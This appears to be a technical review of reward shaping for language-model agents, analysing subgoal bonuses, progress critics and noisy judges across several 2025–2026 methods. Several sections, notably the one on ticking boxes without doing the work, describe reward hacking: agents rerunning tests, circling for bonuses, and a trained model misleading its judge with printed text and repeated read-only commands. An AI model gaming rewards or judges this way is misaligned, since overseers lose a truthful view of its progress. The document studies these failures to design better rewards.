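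The subgoal can also change before the agent completes it. The algorithm requests a new plan after a fixed number of steps, and can do so when the agent takes too long over a subgoal. Suppose the agent has raised the rating for its old subgoal to 0.9 and the new plan starts with a subgoal rated 0.1. The agent keeps 0.8 in reward without finishing anything, and it may be able to do the same before the next plan.

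The experiments don't show how much this matters in practice. Hounwanou and colleagues switched the shaping reward off in their training run because rating states with a language model would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent also never moved past its first subgoal, because the completion check looked for phrases such as "pick up" and the planner had written subgoals like "Turn left to face east again".

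With the correct pairing, completing a subgoal lowers the potential from near c to near 0, so the agent receives a penalty just as it succeeds. The penalty doesn't change the best policy, but it guides a learner poorly. A designer can avoid the drop by adding the number of completed subgoals to the current rating. On completion, the count rises by 1 and the rating falls by about 1, so the potential stays about the same.

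### Can the scores be arbitrarily wrong?

Hounwanou and colleagues conclude that the language model's score can be arbitrarily wrong at any individual state without changing which policies are optimal. This is true of states in the middle of an episode, given the correct pairing, but not of the final state if its score counts towards the reward.

The problem appears in the paper's own test case, which has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and γ = 0.9. Moving forward takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂, where the episode ends, and the second move gives a reward of 1. The other action, "stay", gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to s₀. Without shaping, the best policy is to go straight to the end, for a discounted return of 0.9.

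They tried four potentials, and going forward remained optimal under all of them. With a potential of 1 in every state, they report a shaped value of 0.71. If the final potential were zero, the value would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The difference is 0.81, which is γ² × 1, the discounted potential of s₂. This term doesn't vanish in a two-step episode, although they describe it as vanishing.

If s₂ has a potential of −20 and the other two states have a potential of zero, finishing is worth 0.9 + 0.81 × (−20) = −15.3. Staying in s₀ forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. Going back and forth between s₀ and s₁ is worth more, about −0.47, because the agent loses 0.1 only on every second step. The agent should therefore avoid finishing the task. This happens for any final potential below about −1.7, so none of the four potentials in the original test can have been that low at s₂.

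There is a reading under which the theorem survives. Suppose reaching s₂ doesn't stop the process, and the agent remains there forever, earning no ordinary reward but still receiving shaping rewards. Each further step then earns

0.9 × (−20) − (−20) = 2.

An endless series of rewards of 2, starting two steps into the episode, is worth 0.81 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 16.2. This cancels the 16.2 the agent lost on arrival, so finishing is worth 0.9 again. The proof by Hounwanou and colleagues concerns endless tasks of this kind and is sound for them, apart from the change of subgoal. Training software normally stops when the episode ends, so the agent never receives these later rewards. Setting the final potential to zero has the same effect as giving the agent the whole series at once.

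A rating between 0 and 1 can't produce a potential of −20, and in this small task, which has a single ending, a positive final potential only makes finishing more attractive. But when there are several possible endings, even ratings within the permitted range can cause problems, as with the shop's failed patch, rated 1, and its successful rollback, rated 1/3. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential won't be zero in final states by itself, so the designer has to set it to zero there.

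### Potentials that change while the agent learns

A progress score usually improves during training, as developers collect more episodes and retrain the model behind it. Some researchers had thought that the potential must settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. They write Φ(s, t) for the potential of state s at time t and use the shaping reward

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

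where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. Both steps that involve s use the number from the agent's arrival there, so the terms cancel as before, however much the potential changes in the meantime.

They tested this in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and earned 100 at the goal. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which on average favoured moving away from the goal. In 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, the agents learned the 41-step route with both potentials, though more slowly than agents without shaping. The result supports the theorem, but the agents stored their values in a table and could revisit every part of a small maze many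 times, so it is weak evidence of how such noise would affect a large model.

If the software looks up the potential of s again when the agent leaves, and the potential has changed in between, the agent keeps the difference. This is the same kind of leftover as at a change of subgoal. It is easy to introduce by accident when a designer fades the shaping out. Bahrpeyma considers a weight w that falls over time and shows that multiplying the whole shaping reward by the current weight is not enough. Each potential needs the weight that applied when the agent reached its state:

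γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s).

Suppose the designer multiplies the whole shaping reward by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over 50 steps of one episode. The reward adds Φ when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, one step later, at a weight 0.02 lower. With γ = 1, an agent that stays at Φ = 0.9 therefore gains a net 0.02 × 0.9 per step, or 0.9 in total. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids this, because the weighted potential is then fixed within each one.

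### Old episodes and new scores

Some algorithms store the agent's past steps and learn from them again later, when the progress model may have changed. Bahrpeyma distinguishes several ways of handling the stored rewards. The software can keep both potentials as they were when the agent took the step, which preserves Devlin and Kudenko's changing-potential construction. It can also recompute both with the current model, which amounts to ordinary shaping with the current potential. Recomputing only the arrival term breaks the cancellation.

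For example, suppose a stored step moved from a state scored 0.4 to one scored 0.5, and the retrained model scores both states 0.2 higher. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is 0.1 whether the software keeps both old scores or recomputes both. If it updates only the second score, the reward becomes 0.3, and the same error inflates the reward for every stored step whose second state the new model scores higher.

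Even with a correct method, the rewards the learner is trying to predict change with each new version of the progress model, and the theorems don't cover that difficulty. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing the ways of storing and recomputing potentials. Bahrpeyma also could not confirm the guarantee for a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko that recomputes stored rewards, because its description doesn't make clear how it treats the two terms. Algorithms that learn only from fresh episodes avoid the storage problem, but their rewards still change as the potential does.

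### Scores that depend on the agent's own policy

A designer can train the progress model on the agent's own episodes, so that the score estimates how often the current agent succeeds from each state. The potential then depends on the policy, and in the ideal case it equals V, the policy's expected return from each state. Since shaping subtracts Φ(start) from that return, every policy, good or bad, then has an expected shaped return of zero.

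This does no harm within a single update if the software holds the potential fixed, because the shaping still cancels and the advantages are still correct. But it makes the shaped return useless for comparing versions of the agent. A developer who used shaped returns to choose among saved models would be choosing at random, or would favour the versions whose progress model underestimated them most at the start.

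Bahrpeyma limits where the theorem for changing potentials applies. If the potential depends only on time, it is enough to prove the theorem for the task with a clock added to its state. If the potential depends on the learner's parameters or stored data, the theorem applies only to a larger process that includes the learner, and it doesn't guarantee that the original task keeps the same optimal policies.

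At least one claimed guarantee of this general kind has failed. According to Bahrpeyma, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to turn arbitrary advice into a safe shaping reward by learning a value function from the advice and using that function as the potential. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method could change the optimal policy and that correcting the method removed much of the benefit. Their replacement uses the advice when choosing actions, gradually reduces its influence to zero, and leaves the reward unchanged.

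### Judges that read the finished episode

A language model that judges progress may read the whole transcript after an episode ends and then score every step. This is convenient, but each score can then depend on what the agent did later. Bahrpeyma's statement of the theorem requires the potential of a state to be known when the agent is in that state.

Suppose the judge gives every intermediate state a potential of 1 if the episode eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed, while the first and final potentials are zero. With γ = 1, a successful episode earns a shaping reward of 1 on the first step, 0 on the steps in between, and −1 on the last step, where it cancels the outcome reward of 1. The total return is still correct. But many algorithms evaluate an action by the rewards that follow it, and after the first step these add up to zero whether the episode succeeded or failed, so the first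 action gets all the credit and the agent learns nothing about the others.

Real judges are less certain than this, so the distortion would be smaller. A designer can prevent it by showing the judge only the transcript up to the step it is scoring.

### Potentials computed from the transcript

Some progress is visible only in the record of what the agent has done. Reproducing the shop's bug, for instance, may leave no trace on the server, so a potential that looked only at the server couldn't reward it. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the potential may depend on the whole history of states an agent has visited. The shaping reward is

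γΦ(h′) − Φ(h),

where h is the history so far and h′ is the same history with one more state. The proof is the familiar one, with histories in place of states, and it carries over to a transcript.

Their potential, like the one for the numbered flags, rises by a fixed amount with each subgoal achieved in order. They collected subgoals from people and tested the method on moving through four rooms, steering a ball past obstacles, and picking up objects with a robot. With this shaping, the algorithm learned faster than it did without shaping or with a potential that was high only in the subgoal states. The latter potential gives an agent a reward for reaching a subgoal and takes it back when the agent leaves, even when leaving is the right move.

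The condition on the final state still applies. Okudo and Yamada's proof sums an infinite series of rewards, but their published algorithm stops at the end of an episode without resetting the subgoal count to zero. An agent that could finish in several ways would therefore keep more reward if it achieved more subgoals before finishing, as with the shop's checklist.

A transcript only grows, so an agent that goes in circles on a website never returns to an earlier transcript. If a judge gives longer transcripts higher scores, the agent could earn small rewards by circling. This resembles the bicycle's failure, but here the agent loses the whole gain when the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode. Without discounting, circling earns nothing overall, and with the correct discount it still can't improve on the policy that was best without shaping.

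The potential can also use information the agent never sees, such as the results of hidden tests. The agent's next action doesn't affect the current hidden state, so subtracting that state's potential lowers the expected return of every available action equally. The shaping reward will seem noisier to the agent, because part of it depends on information missing from the transcript.

### Noisy judges

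A language model can give the same transcript different scores when asked twice. The maze experiment suggests asking for the score only once, when the agent arrives at a state, and storing it for use when the agent leaves. The score may be far from the truth, but its error cancels because the same score is added once and subtracted once.

If the software scores a state again when the agent leaves it, instead of reusing the score from arrival, the difference between the two scores' errors remains in the total reward. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ = 1. Over 64 intermediate states, the sum of these differences averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is larger than the difference in reward between success and failure. The best policy doesn't change, but the agent needs many more episodes to find it.

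Errors that lean in one direction are worse. A judge might rate the same state slightly higher as the result of one action than as the starting point for the next, perhaps because the two prompts differ. If the gap averages 0.02, an agent earns about 1.3 points over 64 steps just by continuing to act, which is more than it would earn for restoring the shop's payments.

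## Rewards for completing subgoals

Designers who train language-model agents often reward the agent for each item it completes on a checklist, rather than defining a potential. These rewards can change the best policy, depending on how often one item can earn reward and whether the agent keeps that reward when the episode ends. Whether they help depends on who wrote the checklist and how the software decides that an item is done.

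### Who writes the subgoals

Some environments make subgoals easy to find. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents BEACON, a training method that uses short programs to detect known signs of progress. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the programs check the game's replies for signs that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they look for page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. Someone who knows each environment has to write these programs.

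A language model can also write the list of subgoals. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to split robot-arm tasks into stages and write code that measures progress through them. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that answer questions by searching for documents. It uses GPT-4o to write sub-questions and search queries for each question, and keeps only the queries that return valid results from at least half of its search engines.

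Lists like these are written before the agent has tried anything, so they may describe a worse method than the agent could find. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, instead derive the list from the agent's own successes. When the agent first completes a phone task, GPT-4o turns that episode into a list of milestones, then revises the list when a later success takes a better path. In the shop, this could put the rollback on the checklist. Rolling back succeeds twice as often as the other route, so if the agent takes each route half the time, there is a two-in-three chance that the first list would come from a rollback.

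With a 7-billion-parameter model, the revised lists led to 44.0% success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, compared with 41.4% for fixed lists written by people, a difference of about three tasks. On a second benchmark, the human-written lists did slightly better, at 63.0% compared with 61.1%.

The agent can also set its own subgoals, as in *HIPIF* (2026). In *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), the agent explores the task and writes a plan, which other language models turn into stages. An agent rewarded for completing its own plan has an incentive to plan easy stages. *Lean4AgenticRL* removes the direct incentive by training the planning text on the outcome reward alone.

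### How the software decides that a subgoal is done

A program can check some conditions exactly, such as whether the tests pass. For conditions in ordinary language, Zheng and colleagues use a small text encoder as a classifier. It turns descriptions of the agent's action and the next milestone into vectors, and the software counts the milestone as reached if the vectors are similar enough. On 500 human-labelled pairs, the classifier was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o, but it took 11 seconds for the whole set instead of 780. That speed matters when training requires a check at every step. However, the encoder compares only descriptions, so it can't detect when a correctly described tap had no effect on the phone.

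In Lean4AgenticRL, each stage of the plan has conditions that must hold before and after it. The system checks these conditions in Python or Lean (a language for machine-checked proofs) where code can decide them, and uses a language model to judge the rest. Lean can guarantee that the system combines the answers correctly, but not that the model's answers are true.

To measure the errors, Wang, Friedland and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, review 5,912 stage verdicts. It disagreed with 4.84% of them, most often because the judge had seen only part of a long record. It also found faults in 8.03% of the conditions themselves, so some stages had the wrong requirements. The researchers examined 180 of the reviewer's decisions and found one mistake.

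### Three payment rules

The designer has to decide what reward the agent gets when the software ticks an item. Let α be the total weight of the shop's checklist, so that each of the three items is worth α/3. An every-time bonus gives α/3 whenever a condition fires, even if it has fired before. A once-only bonus gives α/3 only the first time. A closed potential gives the same rewards as the once-only bonus but subtracts them on the last step.

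The once-only bonus is itself a difference of potentials. Let n be the number of different items the agent has completed so far, and let Φ = n/3. The first completion of an item raises Φ by 1/3, and nothing lowers it. With γ = 1, the bonus at every step is therefore

α[Φ(h′) − Φ(h)],

where h is the transcript before the step and h′ the transcript after it. The bonus breaks the theorem's conditions only at the end of the episode, where Φ should return to zero but stays at its last value. The agent keeps α times the share of the checklist it completed. (With γ below 1, the bonus also lacks the discount on the next potential.)

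In the table, N is the number of times the agent on the checklist route reruns the tests after they have passed. For simplicity, only the "tests pass" subgoal can be rewarded more than once.

| Payment rule | Direct route | Checklist route | Checklist route looks better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every-time bonus | 0.6 + α/3 | 0.3 + α + Nα/3 | α > 0.9/(N + 2) |
| Once-only bonus | 0.6 + α/3 | 0.3 + α | α > 0.45 |
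| Closed potential | 0.6 | 0.3 | never |

The threshold for the once-only bonus is still 0.45, so keeping α at 0.1 is safe. With that α, the rollback is worth about 0.63 and the patch 0.40.

The same weight is not safe if the agent receives the bonus every time. The gap between the routes is about 0.23, and each repeated test run adds about 0.03, so seven repeats make the routes equal and an eighth makes the patch score higher. An agent with 50 spare steps could earn about 1.67 from repeats alone, more than it would earn for restoring payments. Lowering the weight α helps only up to a point, because with 50 repeats the patch still scores higher at any α above about 0.017.

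The closed potential avoids both problems at any weight.

### Bonuses that repeat and bonuses that don't

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, tested bonus rewards in a small version of Pacman. The agent wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it, and each pellet disappears once eaten. When the agent earned 10 points for winning and lost 10 for being caught, with no other reward, it won 0.6% of games after 1,000 training episodes. When it also earned a point for each pellet, it won 78.0%.

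The researchers then added a point for every move the agent survived. The agent won 2.5% of games after 1,000 episodes and 12.9% after 2,500, while agents without this bonus won at least 96%. It had learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating. Survival is a sensible subgoal, since an agent that gets caught can't win, but the agent earns reward for it at every step.

Besides disappearing, the pellets have the advantage that every winning game involves eating all of them, so the bonus adds the same total to every way of winning. Zhai and colleagues prove a related result for tasks in which actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent can reach each subgoal only once. If every path to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order, rewarding them reduces the computation needed to find a successful policy, and the agent still takes the shortest path. In one small maze, the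 number of rounds of calculation fell from 8 to 3. If paths have different subgoals, the rewards still reduce computation under suitable conditions, but the agent may settle on a longer path.

The shop has several paths in this sense. Both routes include reproducing the bug, but only one includes writing a patch and passing the tests. If the designer rewarded only "bug reproduced", both routes would gain α/3 and the rollback would stay ahead at any weight. The agent would get less guidance, because nothing after the first item would earn a bonus.

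### Why designers leave the potential open

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode adds a penalty to the last step, even when the agent succeeds, so an untrained agent may at first learn to avoid submitting. The penalty grows with α.

Closing the potential also removes partial credit from the total. A failed attempt gets a return of zero whether it completed all of the checklist or none of it, so an algorithm that compares only the totals of whole attempts learns nothing extra from the checklist. Designers usually add subgoals to tell such attempts apart, and an open potential lets them do so.

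StepSearch shows how an open, once-only rule can work in practice. For each document needed to answer a question, the software records m, the best match the agent has retrieved so far. If a new search retrieves a document with match c, the agent earns

max(c − m, 0),

averaged over the needed documents. Suppose three searches give matches of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 for one document. They earn 0.3, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.7, the best match. Repeating a search earns nothing, and a separate penalty applies to documents the agent has already retrieved. The agent keeps the total even if it answers wrongly, but here the subgoals are close to necessary, because the documents contain the facts that the answer requires.

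StepSearch, with a 3-billion-parameter model, reached a word-overlap score of 0.273 on one set of hard questions. Search-R1, a search agent trained without rewards for individual searches, scored 0.146. The two agents also learned from different training questions, so it's unclear from this comparison how much the rewards for individual searches contributed.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues follow the theorem more closely. They reward their simulated robots with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus a bonus for success, and cite the theorem in support. On two difficult tasks the robots reached nearly 100% success, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. The reward has the same form on every step, including the last, so a robot keeps its final progress score. This probably does little harm in tasks where the score is highest when the robot has succeeded, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is harmless.

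### The case for rewarding partial progress

The risk of a reversed preference has to be weighed against the partial progress that goes unrewarded without subgoal rewards. Wang, Yan and colleagues measured how often this happened while training a small model with GRPO on ALFWorld. Throughout training, between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and so received no reward. Fewer than 27% of attempts succeeded.

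The outcome reward also penalizes correct early actions in attempts that later fail. Wang, Yan and colleagues examined actions that the agent repeated in the same state across several attempts, and found that at the peak, more than 40% had been rewarded in one attempt and penalized in another. In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found such conflicts in 38.71% of one web-agent dataset and 26.95% of another.

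Such conflicts average out over enough attempts, but long tasks often have too few attempts for this to happen. Chen and colleagues merged identical web pages from different attempts into a tree, which let them label single steps instead of whole attempts. With the same learning algorithm, this raised success on 300 live web tasks from 27.1% to 34.4%. Their full method, which adds a score for progress towards the goal and a penalty for going in circles, reached 38.4%.

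Experiments with phone agents provide some further support. When Zheng and colleagues stopped rewarding failed attempts in proportion to the milestones they reached, performance dropped more than with any other change they tested. On the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, the agent's success rate was 14.3% before training, 9.5% after training with outcome rewards, and 19.0% after training with milestone rewards. But these percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 4 tasks out of 21, so they are weak evidence on their own.

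Partial credit can also show learning that the outcome reward does not reflect. Wang, Friedland and colleagues tracked their larger model's attempts at one coding task during training. The model failed before training and after 40 and 80 training steps, and it received the same outcome reward each time, but the share of stages it completed rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. It solved the task after 120 steps.

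### Splitting an attempt at its milestones

BEACON tries to give credit for early progress without losing sight of the outcome. It cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones. An action in a completed segment receives

R × 0.95ᵏ,

where R is the milestone reward and k is the number of steps left until the milestone. An action ten steps before it gets about 60% of the full amount. Actions after the last milestone in a failed attempt get nothing.

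The training algorithm then adds two scores. One compares the outcome of the whole attempt with the outcomes of other attempts at the same task, as in GRPO. The other compares an action's milestone reward with the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same milestone. Later mistakes don't affect the second score.

Suppose R = 1 and two attempts reach a milestone, one in 10 steps and the other in 20. Their average rewards per step are about 0.80 and 0.64, so the comparison value is 0.72. The faster attempt's actions score +0.08 on average and the slower one's −0.08, so the milestone score favours reaching a milestone quickly. The comparison excludes attempts that never reach the milestone, so reaching it earns no fixed bonus over failing to reach it. Although BEACON starts from a once-only reward, it differs from an ordinary one in this respect.

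A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 75.6% of WebShop tasks after training with BEACON, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% after GRPO. The largest gain was on long ALFWorld tasks, where the success rate was 53.5% with GRPO and 92.9% with BEACON. Those two figures are identical to the ones for a single type of task, in which the agent has to find two objects, so they cover only part of the 128 test episodes. All runs used the same random seed.

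The milestones seem to matter. When Wang, Yan and colleagues cut the attempts at random places instead of at milestones, ALFWorld success was 74.2%, barely higher than with GRPO. With half the milestones missing, it was 82.8%, so the method still helps when the checker overlooks some progress.

The most informative test removed the score for the whole attempt and kept only the milestone score. Success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below GRPO. The researchers think the agent learned actions that reached milestones but led to failure later. On WebShop, where milestones agree better with success, the same change left the success rate at 67.9%. The harm from relying on milestones alone therefore depended heavily on the task, and a designer would not know in advance whether a new task is more like ALFWorld or WebShop.

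Zheng and colleagues found that the weight given to milestone rewards also matters. Success on AndroidWorld rose from 39.7% with no milestone reward to 44.0% at a weight of 0.3, stayed high up to 0.75 and declined at 0.9. They suggest that at high weights the intermediate rewards begin to overshadow the final objective. One would expect this pattern from the shop's arithmetic, though the experiment doesn't show which actions the agent came to prefer.

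### Ticking a box without doing the work

Even a bonus given only once can be exploited if the agent can pass the check without making progress. Wang, Friedland and colleagues describe a condition that requires repeated attempts to fix a fault and try again. An agent could run the same test several times without changing anything, and a language-model judge might accept this as persistence.

Their stage rewards are already set so that no step in a failed attempt can outscore one in a successful attempt. A successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one −1, and passing or failing a stage adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful attempt but only 0.2 in a failed one. Steps in successful attempts therefore earn 0.5 or 1.5 before any penalties, and steps in failed attempts earn −0.8 or −1.2.

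This doesn't by itself ensure that the better route earns more reward. Suppose the judge passes every stage of the shop's patch and fails every stage of the rollback. A step of the patch then earns 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.11 on average, and a step of the rollback earns 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.2 = −0.18. The patch has the higher average reward per step, although it succeeds half as often as the rollback.

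A further rule prevents this in most cases. The system makes 32 attempts at each task and uses stage rewards only if none of them succeed or at least 75% do. In the shop, where about 45% would succeed, the agent would almost always learn from the outcome alone. When every attempt fails, there are no successes for the stage rewards to outweigh, but they are also the only signal the agent learns from, so nothing corrects an agent that games them.

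To discourage agents from gaming the reward, the system adds six checks that can lower a step's reward but never raise it. They penalize, for example, a third consecutive run of the same command, a command that only waits or prints fixed text, and a repeated command when nothing has changed since the last run. A step that fails one of these checks earns at most −1, even in a successful attempt.

The researchers anticipated the rerun test but don't report seeing an agent use it to satisfy that condition. They did observe the broader problem when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps without the penalties. This model repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with the penalties. According to the researchers, it quickly learned to mislead the judge with actions such as printing text and repeating read-only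 commands.

That model solved 49.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software faults, while the model trained with the penalties solved 56.0%. The untrained model solved 44.0%, so performance improved somewhat with the stage rewards even while the agent was exploiting them. With the penalties, the researchers saw almost none of the behaviour that the six rules cover, but the agent could still have found other ways to satisfy the judge.

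The penalties can also apply to useful work. If the shop's payments failed only now and then, a careful agent would repeat the same test purchase several times in a row before submitting, and the rules would penalize the repetition.

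## Rewards from estimates of progress

An agent with a checklist earns shaping reward only when it completes an item, but a progress estimate can also reward or penalize it between items, whenever the estimated score changes. This closely resembles potential-based shaping, with the score as the potential. Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind reward web agents this way, and Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, do the same for agents that answer questions by searching. Both groups cite the potential-based shaping theorem, but neither group's published reward formulas fully meet its conditions.

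### From subgoals to a score at every step

MiRA is a training method from Wang, Gooding and colleagues. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write subgoals, typically four per task, from the instruction and a screenshot of the first page. For a shopper asking about a recent order, the subgoals were to open the account page, go to the order history, find the latest order, and read its status and arrival date.

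The share of completed subgoals stays flat for several steps and then jumps. To get a smoother signal, the researchers draw a straight line from each completion to the next. In their example, a successful attempt takes nine steps. The agent completes its three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6, then spends three more steps scrolling and checking. The last line runs to step 9 instead of step 6 so that these closing steps also earn some reward. The table shows the labels and the rewards the agent would get if the scores matched them exactly and the shaping weight α were 0.3, the value the researchers chose.

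| Step | Event | Progress label | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2 | First subgoal | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 3 | | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Second subgoal | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 | | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Third subgoal | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 7 | | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 8 | | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 9 | Episode ends | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The agent earns no more reward for completing the third subgoal than for the scrolling that follows it. Each stretch between labels is worth a third of the total, so the agent earns more per step when the stretch is short.

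These labels could not serve as a potential themselves, because they use hindsight. The label at step 3 is 0.50 only because the agent goes on to complete the second subgoal at step 4. The researchers therefore train a critic, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with an extra output layer, to predict the label from the task, the actions so far and the current page. Its score, P, uses nothing that happens later, as the theorem requires. The agent then earns

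α[P(next state) − P(current state)]

at each step, in addition to the outcome reward. The researchers keep training the critic as the agent improves, but their algorithm computes both scores in the formula with the same version of the critic. Updates to the critic therefore leave no remainder of the kind that arises when only one of the two scores changes.

### A critic that sees only successes

The data for the first version of the critic came from earlier agents' attempts at 1,237 tasks. The researchers kept only successful attempts with fewer than 15 steps and no long run of identical actions. They reasoned that failed attempts contain detours that don't represent real progress.

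This makes the labels cleaner, but the critic can't learn how often a state leads to failure. P estimates how far along an attempt would be if it were going to succeed. In the shop, suppose the agent has written a patch that passes the tests, and that such patches work 30% of the time. The successful attempts are almost finished at this point, so the critic learns to give the state a score near 1. The failed attempts look the same up to this point, but the critic isn't trained on them. A critic trained to predict success would give the state a score of 0.3.

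Wang, Gooding and colleagues' subgoals allow some of this error. In the comparison with final results, about 21% of the episodes that completed every subgoal failed. If the success rate in this test was 43%, the trained agent's rate on the benchmark, then about 12% of the failed episodes had completed every subgoal. In such a failure, the critic is unlikely to lower its score, and the agent can collect nearly as much shaping reward as in a success.

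The list did better as a graded score. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.84, meaning that in a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one has the larger share of subgoals completed about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers refined the prompts for writing subgoals with the same validation procedure. The episodes also came from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the figures are weaker evidence about an untrained agent's attempts.

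Another problem is that the interpolation needs a completion time for every subgoal, but the published method gives no rule for subgoals that the agent never completes. About 40% of the successful episodes in this test skip a subgoal. A successful rollback in the shop skips two of the three. If its labels stop at 1/3, the critic learns that rolling back makes little progress, whereas if they rise to 1, it learns that a rollback can finish the job. The second rule would remove much of the shop's problem, so the choice of rule could decide which route the reward encourages.

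### What MiRA achieved

The benchmark, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks on imitations of real websites, including a discussion forum, a map and a shop's administration pages. All the agents in the table use Gemma3-12B.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on demonstrations | 30.9% |
| WebRL | 35.1% |
| MiRA without the progress critic | about 35% |
| MiRA | 43.0% |

MiRA solved about 13 more tasks than WebRL. The third row is the best evidence that the progress rewards were responsible. It shows MiRA without the critic but with everything else, including how it selects new practice tasks from past failures, and this version did no better than WebRL. MiRA's gains over WebRL were largest on GitLab, a site for managing code (from 43.3% to 56.7%), and on the shop's administration pages (from 40.0% to 54.3%). Both involve procedures with a fairly fixed order. On the map tasks,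 success stayed at 30.8%.

However, the progress rewards have to be small, because larger ones did worse than none. In a separate test on held-out tasks, the agent's success rate was 30.9% with α = 0 (no progress reward), 36.4% with α = 0.3, 28.5% with α = 0.5 and 25.5% with α = 0.8.

### Testing MiRA's two statements about the theorem

Wang, Gooding and colleagues describe their approach, MiRA, as pragmatic shaping rather than classical potential-based shaping. That is accurate, because MiRA uses a discount factor of 0.9 but leaves it out of the shaping reward, and it doesn't set the final potential to zero.

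The reason they give is less convincing. They say exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in complex environments because the true potentials are unknown, but the theorem holds for any potential, including the scores of a poor critic. They could restore the strict form by multiplying the next score by 0.9 and replacing the last score with zero. The agent might learn more slowly with that reward, for the reasons that lead designers to leave checklist potentials open, but nothing about the website makes the reward hard to compute.

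They also say that the progress critic does not bias the optimal policy away from completing the task. They argue that a second critic, which predicts success, learns only from real outcomes. But that critic serves as a baseline for judging actions, and the algorithm adds the shaping reward before it computes the advantages that train the agent. They also argue that the shaping signals come only from successful attempts. The progress critic does learn only from successful attempts, but the algorithm applies it to every attempt in a batch, including the failures.

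Without discounting, the agent would keep 0.3[P(end) − P(start)] on top of the outcome reward. Since P lies between 0 and 1, a failed episode could not earn more than a successful one with the same start. A route with a lower success rate could earn more on average than a better one only if their success rates differed by less than 0.3. In the shop they differ by exactly 0.3, and if P equals the completed share of the checklist, the rollback still earns more on average, 0.70 compared with 0.60.

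With a discount factor of 0.9, this margin disappears, because an outcome reward of 1 at the ninth step is worth only 0.43 at the first, while the progress rewards arrive earlier and lose less value. Suppose both of the shop's routes take nine steps. The agent that writes a patch earns all the progress rewards in the nine-step example, whether or not the patch works. The agent that rolls back the release earns only the first two, because its score stays at 1/3.

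| | Direct route | Checklist route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome reward, discounted | 0.258 | 0.129 |
| MiRA's shaping reward, discounted | 0.095 | 0.226 |
| Total with MiRA's formula | 0.353 | 0.355 |
| Total with the strict form | 0.258 | 0.129 |

The patch now has a very slightly higher return, although it works half as often. A real rollback would probably take fewer steps than a patch, which would favour the rollback. In longer episodes the outcome reward shrinks further, to 0.23 by the fifteenth step. The formula can therefore change the optimal policy, so the general claim that it doesn't is wrong.

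The test of different weights supports the same conclusion. Wang, Gooding and colleagues attribute the drop at high α to agents overfitting to subgoal progress at the expense of completing the task. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their statement that the subgoal scores leave the final target unmodified. The drop doesn't prove that the scores change the target, since even strict potential-based shaping can slow learning when its weight is too large, and the researchers didn't run the strict form for comparison.

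### Do uninformative subgoals lose their influence?

The researchers describe a further safeguard. They argue that if a subgoal is uncorrelated with success, the critic's prediction error for it stays high and the subgoal's influence on the reward shrinks.

But prediction error measures how predictable a label is, and a useless subgoal can be very predictable. Suppose one of four subgoals is "open the home page", and the agent does this at the first step of every attempt. Completing it doesn't distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail, yet the critic can predict its label almost perfectly and the agent receives a quarter of the shaping reward for it. A useful subgoal can also be hard to predict. Finding the error that explains the shop's failed payments might take two steps or twenty, so the critic would often misjudge how close the agent was to finding it.

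The training data weaken the safeguard further. Only a comparison of successful and failed attempts can show that a subgoal is unrelated to success, and the critic learns only from successful ones. The labels also rise from 0 to 1 over every successful attempt, whatever the subgoals are. When the critic can't predict when the agent will complete a subgoal, it learns an average of the possible labels. This spreads the reward for that subgoal over neighbouring steps but leaves the total about the same.

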